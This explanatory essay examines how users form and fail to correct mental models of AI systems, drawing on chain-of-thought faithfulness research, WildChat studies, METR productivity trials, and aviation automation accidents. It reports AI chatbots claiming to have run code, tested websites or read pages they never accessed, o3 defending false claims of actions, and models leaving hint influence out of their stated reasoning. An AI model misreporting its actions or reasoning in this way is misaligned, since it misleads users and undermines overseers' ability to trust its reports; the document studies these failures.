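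These rates determine how much a reader can infer from reasoning that mentions no hint. Suppose a hint changes 29% of answers, and a model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the model mentions 40% of the hints that did have an effect, the chance that a hint changed a given answer falls from 29% to 20% when the reasoning doesn't mention one. If it mentions 90%, the chance falls to 4%. An ordinary user doesn't know how often her model mentions the hints that affect it, so she can't tell how strongly a missing mention suggests that no hint changed the answer.

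The percentages also depend on how researchers define a mention. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Differences in method are too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but they mean that small differences between studies are not very informative.

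Users who read only a model's final answer miss most of the acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning.

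Whether a model mentions a hint can depend even more on the hint's content. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who saw it mention a harmful hint might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to mention helpful ones too.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to standard test questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is the first river longer than the second?" and "Is the second river longer than the first?", and gives a different argument for each answer, at least one of the arguments can't be the real reason. Reasoning models did better than others in this study but were still not entirely faithful.

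Even researchers often take written reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 244 treated it as a way of making a model interpretable. Of the 42 on medical AI, 16 did so.

### When written reasoning is informative

Failing to mention a hint may be a less serious fault than these tests imply. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, and any account of it in sentences must leave things out. On multi-step reasoning questions, they found that many explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. They also found that explanations mentioned hints much more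 often when models could generate more text.

An explanation can mislead a user by leaving out the part she needs. For example, a user who suggests an answer and then asks for an independent opinion mainly wants to know whether her suggestion affected that opinion. The same omission may not matter if she only wants to check that each step of a calculation follows from the one before.

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin and colleagues ruled out only the simple account in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. They found that a bias could change the answer without appearing in the reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

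Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. According to Young, they cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when a step is wrong, the model probably didn't need that step, but if the answer changes, the written reasoning helps produce it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

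This supports the view in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that involve planning or many steps. A model can copy a hinted answer to a multiple-choice question without a scratchpad, so it can leave the hint out of its written reasoning and still give that answer. In a calculation too long to do in one go, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. METR's experiments suggest that written reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

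Developers who monitor a model look for signs of particular kinds of behaviour, often across many runs. A user who reads one explanation is usually deciding whether to trust an answer or what to ask next. The explanation is more useful to her if the task was hard enough that the model needed its written steps, and if she can check those steps herself. In the addition example, the model didn't need to write out the carrying or any other step, because it gave the answer before the explanation.

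### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can also mislead users about how much they know. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how things work better than they do. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how one of them works, and then to rate themselves again. People gave themselves lower ratings the second time. They had mistaken being familiar with a device for knowing how it worked, and noticed the gaps only when they tried to explain it.

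In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations. Their participants, who had no technical background, saw explanations of how much each input had pushed a model's individual predictions up or down. From these, they had to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Most users of AI systems are never examined this way, so nothing prompts them to lower their estimate of how well they understand the system.

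Both experiments concern how well people think they understand something, whereas Rismani and colleagues tested whether real understanding helps people catch a system's errors. Their 48 participants all had little experience with AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked: a language model generates likely continuations of the text, and the software filters them before showing them to the user.

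Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job in customer service. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five suggestions for continuing the letter. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar error into two of every five suggestions. They expected the people who knew how the system worked to accept fewer of the faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer errors.

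The longer video improved understanding, as measured by three questions about how the assistant worked. But the people who watched it accepted a larger number of flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Their letters also contained more errors per word, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They rated the assistant as easier to use. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, and their letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

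Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the system seem competent and so led people to trust it too much. One participant said the introduction enabled her to use good suggestions and "dismiss them if they are bad". Alternatively, people who knew how the assistant worked may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions and less to the spelling. Every participant noticed errors in some suggestions, so those who left errors in their letters already knew that suggestions could contain them, but none described knowingly leaving one in.

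The evidence for this backfiring effect is weak. The finding about accepted suggestions came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the difference in ease of use was not significant once the researchers corrected for the five ratings they tested. A pilot had the opposite result, although its eight participants were far too few to settle anything. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by participants who knew only how to use the assistant, compared with 11% for those who also knew how it worked.

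The group that saw the short video also had more native English speakers (two-thirds, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one). Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this explained who accepted flawed suggestions. But the count of errors in the finished letters also includes mistakes in sentences people wrote themselves, where native speakers have an advantage. The experiment does show that a better understanding of a system doesn't guarantee better checking. The video explained where suggestions came from, which doesn't help people spot misspelt words.

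### What replies teach users about an assistant's abilities

Users also learn what a system can do from how it responds to their requests. O'Brien and colleagues studied this in WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run code, receive files or remember earlier conversations. Any request that assumed one of these abilities was a possible sign that the user misunderstood what the chatbot could do.

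O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then read the ones it flagged. They found 450 in which the user appeared to assume an ability the chatbot lacked. This is a minimum because the screening may have missed others. The researchers call these cases potential misconceptions because some users may have been testing the chatbot without expecting it to succeed.

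| What the request assumed | Conversations | Chatbot explicitly refused | Users who assumed it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the web | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Working as a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Producing images or sound | 62 | 63% | 0% |

*The four most common assumptions. The last column is the share of users who made the same assumption in more than one conversation, counting each internet address as one user.*

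Explicit refusals such as "I cannot browse the internet" appeared in only 31% of the 450 conversations. They sometimes worked well, as when users who had sent a link responded by pasting in the text they wanted the chatbot to read. In other conversations, the chatbot gave an answer with a caveat, or supplied a program when the user had asked for a number or a picture.

Some replies described actions the chatbot had not taken. When one user asked about a page of software documentation, the chatbot listed "key points from the linked website", but they described a different method from the one on the page. It told another user that it had tested its code against a website. When asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389, it wrote a short program and showed its supposed output, which listed two combinations. Both do add up to 389, but each includes a number that wasn't among the eleven. A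 user who checked only the addition might have concluded that the chatbot could run code.

Correct answers could sustain the same beliefs. A language model can often give the correct output of a few lines of beginner's Python without running them, because its training data contained many similar examples. Similarly, when users sent the chatbot a link to a well-known dataset about Titanic passengers, its code used the real column names, even though it couldn't open the link. For an obscure weather dataset, it invented columns called Month, Day and Hour. When the user ran the code and got an error message, the chatbot replied that these columns didn't seem to exist and advised the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly. The chatbot had guessed the names, but its explanation gave the user a reason to blame the data and discount the chatbot's error.

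Some users did notice that the chatbot's claims about what it was doing were false. One, playing a game similar to chess, asked it to call a random function to choose a rook's moves, and it said the function had returned a 3. The user asked over several turns whether any such function had run, until the chatbot said the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". Few people would keep questioning an answer that looked right.

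O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users correct a wrong belief when they can see the system fail. None of the 62 users who asked a text-only chatbot for a picture or other non-text output, which it can't easily fake, was seen to do so again. Of the 144 users who assumed the chatbot had web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, perhaps because it can easily pretend to have read a web page. But people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. The refusal rates are also biased upward, because the researchers didn't count requests to draw a picture, do a calculation or run code if the user seemed content to receive a program.

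These models are now old, and many current assistants can search the web and run code. The question is no simpler for users, because the same model can have these abilities in one product and lack them in another. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter as an optional feature for paying subscribers, and only later made it a default. Newer models can also misreport what they have done. O'Brien and colleagues cite a technical report which found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and defended those claims at length when users challenged it.

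O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the interface itself show what an assistant can do, and especially which common features it lacks. Users may not learn this by asking the assistant. One user who wanted to compare two data files sent links to them. The chatbot asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it said it couldn't receive files.

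## Why most errors never correct the user's expectations

An AI system can make many errors without changing what its users expect of it. An error corrects a wrong expectation only if the user checks the output, recognises the error, attributes it to the right cause and then changes the expectation.

### From an error to a changed belief

The chance that a single error corrects the user's expectations is

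*c* · *r* · *a* · *u*,

where *c* is the chance that she checks the output, *r* the chance that she recognises the error if she checks, *a* the chance that she then blames the right cause, and *u* the chance that she changes her expectations as a result. If each of these is 60%, only 13% of errors lead to a correction. With a system that fails in 2% of uses, that is one correction in about 390 uses, or a year and a half at one use per working day. Even if she recognised every error in the outputs she checked, only 22% of errors would correct her.

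At every step, something could keep the charity analyst from correcting her expectations of the assistant. She didn't check the summary that missed the withdrawn finding, and a quick comparison with the report's opening pages would not have revealed the error. She blamed the missing recommendation on the scan. If she had learned about the ten-page limit, she might have assumed it applied only to reports and kept trusting the assistant with 40-page board minutes.

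Users can learn of some errors without checking for them, either because the answer is obvious nonsense or because a colleague or customer reports the error.

### How often users react to a failure

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs that O'Brien and colleagues also used. They found at least one failure in 62,557 conversations (63%). In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, which Potts and Sudhof call an invisible failure. In 12%, the user reacted, for instance by complaining, correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. The other 9% contained both kinds of failure.

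The three most common patterns each occurred in more conversations than all purely visible failures combined. In a "walkaway", the conversation ends with the user's request unresolved and no complaint. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a question the user didn't ask, but the answer is plausible enough that nobody points this out. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

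A user who believes the answer in a confidence trap doesn't recognise the error, but a user in a walkaway may have. Potts and Sudhof think walkaways are so common because failures often lead people to abandon the conversation, and someone who leaves for that reason has noticed the failure. But a log shows only what people typed, so a user who sees that an answer is wrong and closes the window to look it up elsewhere leaves the same record as one who believes it.

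In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log could not contain a reaction to the reply. Overall, 79% of failures were invisible, compared with 50% in the longer conversations, so more than half of all failures must have come from one-message conversations. The 50% figure is therefore a better guide to how often users don't react to a failure, but it is probably still too high because it includes failures in the chatbot's last reply, which the user never answered.

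The labels came from AI models. Three models tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation, to decide whether there had been a failure and of what kind. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked from the same reports, their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When they read the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62, and only 0.16 for the walkaway. The higher figure mainly shows that the two models interpret the same report in the same way. Potts and Sudhof developed their categories by reading conversations themselves, but the agreement they report is between models, which can agree on a wrong label. Potts and Sudhof also work at Bigspin AI, a company that analyses such failures, so they have a commercial interest in the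 result.

Because WildChat's chatbots are old, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was unavoidable because no user read the new replies.

The fall in the failure rate is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could reliably detect failures in the old conversations because it was far more capable than the chatbots in them. In the newer test, it judged its own replies and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed some errors.

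The kinds of fault that remained may matter more for users' mental models. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced the older chatbots, the tag for drifting off topic disappeared, and the tag for a stalled conversation fell from 8.3% of cases to 0.4%. The tag for making an unstated assumption about the request fell only from 15.8% to 10%. Users can easily see that a reply is off topic, but an unstated assumption is harder to spot. If obvious faults disappear faster than hidden ones, users will meet fewer errors but recognise a smaller share of them. This is tentative, because the annotating models often applied the unstated-assumption tag to different replies.

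### What skilled users notice

Some users are much more likely than others to react when something goes wrong. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 26,958 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, drawn from a larger version of WildChat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency, or skill in using AI, in each conversation on a four-level scale. For most of the analysis, Potts and Sudhof removed two large groups of near-identical conversations, which left 20,969.

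| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Average complexity of the task (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |

*Failures in conversations at the lowest and highest levels of user skill.*

The most skilled users had far more failures than the least skilled, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But invisible failures, which pass without a reaction from the user, occurred in about 14% of their conversations, compared with 21% for the least skilled (the product of the first two rows).

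Part of this difference comes from how skill and visibility were defined. The model rated users as skilled partly because they questioned answers and refined their requests, and a failure counted as visible if the user responded to it in much the same way. The ratings also describe conversations rather than people, so someone who questions an answer about her own profession may accept one about her tax return.

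Potts and Sudhof also conclude that skilled users have more success, which they define as a conversation with no sign of failure. In the raw figures, the most skilled users succeed less often, at 36% compared with 76%. Greater skill went with more success in a regression that held constant the task's complexity and subject, the number of messages and the number of skilled behaviours. But the number of messages partly depends on whether something went wrong. Unskilled users may have long conversations mainly when they are in trouble, while skilled users also have them when they are improving a good answer. Comparing conversations of equal length could therefore make skill look more useful than it is.

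The study shows that some users notice many of the failures they encounter. It did not track those users in later conversations, so it can't show whether noticing a failure changed what they expected next time.

### Choosing what to test

People often test a belief by trying cases that they expect to confirm it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason asked students to work out a rule that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. Many guessed early on that the numbers had to go up by two and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, which also fitted the real rule. Only 6 of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Anyone who had tried 1, 2, 3, expecting it not to fit, would have learned that the numbers didn't have to go up by two.

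Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that testing cases you expect to fit is often sensible. This strategy failed in Wason's task because the true rule was broader than the students' guess, so every set that fitted their guess also fitted the rule. When a guess is broader than the true rule, only cases that fit the guess can show that it is wrong.

Most of the dangerous mistakes about AI systems are of this second kind, in which the user expects too much. The analyst expects good summaries of all her reports but gets them for only some, so giving the assistant reports she expects it to handle could reveal her mistake. She misses it because she keeps giving the assistant similar reports and doesn't check the results. Someone who expects too little is in the position of Wason's students. If they believe an assistant can't read tables and so give it only plain text, nothing it does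 will contradict them.

Klayman and Ha also showed that whether people learn more by testing what they expect to work or what they expect to fail depends on how common successes are. Suppose an early chatbot can do 100 out of 1,000 tasks. A user lists 100 tasks she thinks it can do and is right about 80 of them. A task on her list will surprise her 20% of the time, and a task not on it only about 2% of the time (20 out of 900), so she learns more by trying tasks she expects to work.

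Now suppose that a newer assistant can do 900 of the tasks, and that she is right about 880 of the 900 on her list. A task on the list will surprise her only about 2% of the time, while one off the list will surprise her 20% of the time. As systems improve, people learn less about them from the tasks they naturally assign. Trying tasks off the list can only reveal abilities she had overlooked. To find the 20 tasks she wrongly expects the assistant to do, she has to try the ones on her list, where 98% of attempts succeed, and check the results well enough to recognise a failure.

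### Why reliable service reduces checking

Checking takes time, and a user with a long run of good results has reason to do less of it. Suppose that checking a summary takes ten minutes and an undetected error wastes five hours. If a check catches every error, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate that chance, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes and no failures. After 29 successful checks, the estimate is 1 in 31, and the user can reasonably stop. From then on, she gathers no more evidence about how often the assistant fails, so if she starts giving it a riskier kind of report, she won't know to start checking again.

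People also check less than they should without deciding to. Researchers who study how pilots and operators supervise automated systems call this complacency. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described it as largely a problem of attention. It occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring, it affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had people carry out flight tasks on a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the failures the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. They had little trouble when monitoring the engines was their only task.

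Office users of an AI assistant are nearly always in the harder situation, because they use it to free up time for other work. The assistant's errors are also harder to spot. The participants could see an engine fault by looking at a gauge, but a false sentence in a summary looks like a true one, so more attention would help the analyst less reliably than it would have helped the participants.

Ammari and colleagues cite earlier research in which users accepted a chatbot's wrong answers because their previous experiences with it had been good. So a run of answers that seemed good, some of which may have been wrong, can make a user less likely to notice the next error.

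### Blaming the wrong cause

A user who recognises an error still has to work out what it means. In the study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, experienced users dismissed nonsensical answers as errors, while novices found them uncanny. Neither reaction identifies the kind of question that the system handles badly. "It makes mistakes sometimes" can explain any bad output, so an experienced user may never need to revise her view of what the system can do. The novices revised theirs too broadly. According to Ammari and colleagues, they developed a general fear of AI, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

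Discounting an error can be reasonable each time and still leave the user wrong in the long run. Suppose the analyst has heard that some assistants read only part of a long document, and puts the chance that hers does so at 5%. With such a limit, it is certain to miss a recommendation at the back of a report. Without one, it will still miss the recommendation in 30% of poor scans. After it misses one in a poor scan, the chance of a limit is

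0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 15%,

so she is right to blame the scan. But if the same thing happens with a second poor scan, the chance rises to 37%, and after a third it is 66%. She will discover this only if she keeps count. If she explains each omission separately and starts again from 5%, she will arrive at 15% every time and blame the scan forever.

How a system responds to a complaint may also affect whether the user learns anything. In the student logs that Ammari and colleagues analysed, an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of a student returning the following week, ahead of any measure of completed tasks. Replies in which ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined to try damaged engagement at least as much as outright errors did. The study had only 36 students, and these are correlations. But stating a limitation corrects a wrong expectation most directly, so a developer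 who wants continued use may have a reason to avoid it. If the system instead apologises and gives a better answer, that output is fixed, but the user may still not learn when the problem will return.

Even a correct diagnosis may change only a detail of the user's mental model, as happened with the office staff Tullio and colleagues followed.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also misjudge results that they live with every day. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a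 code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

and adjusted it for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists expected a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

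Going by the trial's average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it. A developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would have estimated about 149 minutes without it. She had no way to check her estimate because she had done the task only once.

The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they were not simply bad at judging time. Their mistake was about the difference AI made. In the screen recordings of 74 tasks that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but the trial didn't test this.

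The slowdown has several possible explanations besides poor AI. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although those who had slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output and the developers' deep knowledge of the code, which left less for AI to contribute. They warn against applying the result to other settings, such as small new projects. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time was also wide, from 2% to 39%.

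These objections matter less for what the trial shows about beliefs. Even if tasks took only 2% longer, at the low end of the range, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving was still 22 percentage points too high. They made that estimate after weeks of using the tools on their own work, in a field where faulty code often produces an error message. Feedback on each output had not given them an accurate view of the overall effect.

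The 2025 slowdown does not necessarily describe AI tools today. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks with newer tools.

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
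| Later experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Measured effect of allowing AI. A negative figure means that tasks took less time.*

Both later estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues think the true saving was probably larger and call their data very weak evidence of its size. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some people. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded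 times were unreliable.

A blogger's reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' expectations may therefore be useful for choosing tasks, even if they are too high. The reanalysis is limited by the same incomplete data.

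Models have also improved since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a language model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between the two models, not the total time AI saves.

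People's estimates of how much AI helps them have grown much faster than anyone can verify. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for quick extra tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. The only study METR knows of that compared beliefs about AI's effect with measured times for the same people is its own trial from early 2025.

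Similar doubts apply to estimates from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one person can speed up far more than a whole company. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had answered with little thought.

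People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are sometimes lower than other estimates. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, which implied that the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with it. Several of them also estimated their own speedup, and all their figures were lower than the model's. This doesn't show that the staff underestimated their gains, because the model usually gave longer times than people did for the same tasks, and METR regards its results as an upper limit.

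METR's staff also reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey of technical workers. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, a published measurement corrected beliefs that everyday use had not. But the staff may have lowered their estimates too far, or AI may be less useful for their work.

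## When the system changes and the user's expectations do not

A user's understanding of an AI system can be accurate one week and wrong the next because the system has changed. Developers retrain models, edit their instructions and move requests between servers, often without changing the product's name or interface.

### What can change behind the same screen

An AI product has several parts that can change separately. The trained model is the neural network, including the numerical weights it acquired in training. The instructions are text, such as a system prompt, that the developer puts before every conversation. The serving software sends each request to a server and picks words using the probabilities the model calculates. The operating mode is a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Stored context is text about the user, such as notes on earlier conversations,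 that the software adds to her requests.

| Part | Example of a change | What the user can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Further training makes answers more agreeable | A new name or release note, if the developer provides one |
| Instructions | A new line asks for shorter answers | Nothing |
| Serving software | Some requests go to the wrong kind of server | Nothing except odd answers |
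| Operating mode | The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium | A small label or menu |
| Stored context | The software saves a note about the user's preferences | In some products, a list of notes she can edit |

*Five parts of an AI product that can change while its interface stays the same.*

Users can seldom tell from the answers which part of the system has changed. If the charity analyst's summaries became shorter, the cause could be a retrained model, a new instruction, a lower effort setting or a saved note that she likes short summaries. She would need to respond differently to each.

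### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Airline pilots had this problem long before chatbots existed. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses that term for situations in which an aircraft's automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. What the crew think they have set the automation to do differs from what it is doing or about to do. One common cause is a mode error, in which someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* describes the same patterns among physicians using computer systems in critical care.

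On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport while trying to land. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was much too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so it began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the thrust stays wherever the pilot puts the levers, and nothing controls the speed automatically.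 The word HOLD appeared on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

At 500 feet, some of the most important readings looked right. The aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, and its speed was exactly the chosen 137 knots. But it was slowing rapidly, its engines were idling, and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. According to the NTSB's slides, *Operational Factors*, the instructor called out "speed" and added thrust at 90 feet, when the speed had fallen to 110 knots, but by then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

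The pilots later told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the chosen speed. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's handling of the flight for the NTSB, explains this expectation in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. The autothrottle has a "wakeup" feature that turns it on if the aircraft flies too slowly, but the feature does not work in HOLD. An article from Informa Markets calls this a paradox, because the autothrottle would have turned on if it had been completely disconnected.

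The pilot flying was experienced but still training on the 777. An instructor had shown him the wakeup feature in a simulator but not the exception, so what he saw was consistent with both "the autothrottle always protects the speed" and "it protects the speed except in HOLD". Cox found that the training slides left out the exception and that Boeing's manual was unclear about it. Many other 777 pilots didn't know about it either.

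According to FlightGlobal, the pilot's ground instructor had encountered the exception himself three times, "still didn't understand it" and described it as an anomaly. A member of the NTSB's board replied that Boeing had designed the aircraft that way. The instructor did warn his students, and UPI's *NTSB* (2013), a news agency report, adds that two of the pilot's classmates remembered the warning. Despite this warning, the pilot still believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, a belief that a simulator session had seemed to confirm.

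An informal habit at the airline may have further hidden the exception. Pilots sometimes turned off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turned one back on. If both were off at once with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle went back to controlling speed. A crew who did this would have cancelled HOLD, perhaps without knowing it had been on. On flight 214, the two switches were never off at the same time, so HOLD was not cancelled this way.

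The NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led him to turn off automatic speed control without meaning to. It did not consider this enough to cause the crash on its own. The crew had also managed the descent badly, monitored the speed too little and abandoned the landing too late, and fatigue probably affected their performance. Cox points out that 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the instructor advancing the throttles, on a clear day with the runway in view. The wrong mental model helps explain why nobody was watching the speed closely, but a crew with the same false belief could have landed safely by checking the speed.

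### Better models, worse decisions

The pilots of flight 214 could have read the word HOLD on a display, but a developer can retrain a model that gives advice without changing anything on the user's screen. The new model may then fail on cases that the old one handled well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

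Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what the old model got right. Let *A*(*x*, *h*) be 1 if model *h* recommends the correct action for case *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The compatibility of a new model *h*₂ with an old model *h*₁ is

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁),

added up over all cases *x*. This is the share of the old model's correct recommendations that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

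This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 of the doctor's patients. Suppose she accepts every recommendation about elderly patients and decides the other cases herself, always correctly, and that neither update introduces new errors on younger patients.

| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 200 elderly patients | 200 | 185 | 200 |
| Right on 800 younger patients | 750 | 795 | 780 |
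| Accuracy | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Compatibility, all patients | | 98.4% | 100% |
| Compatibility, elderly patients only | | 92.5% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions by the doctor | 0 | 15 | 0 |

*Two equally accurate updates to the same model.*

Update A's compatibility of 98.4% is close to the lowest score possible. If the old model has accuracy *a*₁ and the new one *a*₂, they must both be right on at least *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 of the cases, so *C* can't be lower than (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)/*a*₁, which is 97.9% here. When both models are very accurate, you can therefore learn little from the overall score about whether an update is safe for a particular user. That depends on how many new errors fall on the cases she has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues account for this with a stricter definition, calling an update locally compatible if the new model is right on every case where the user trusts the system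 and the old model was right.

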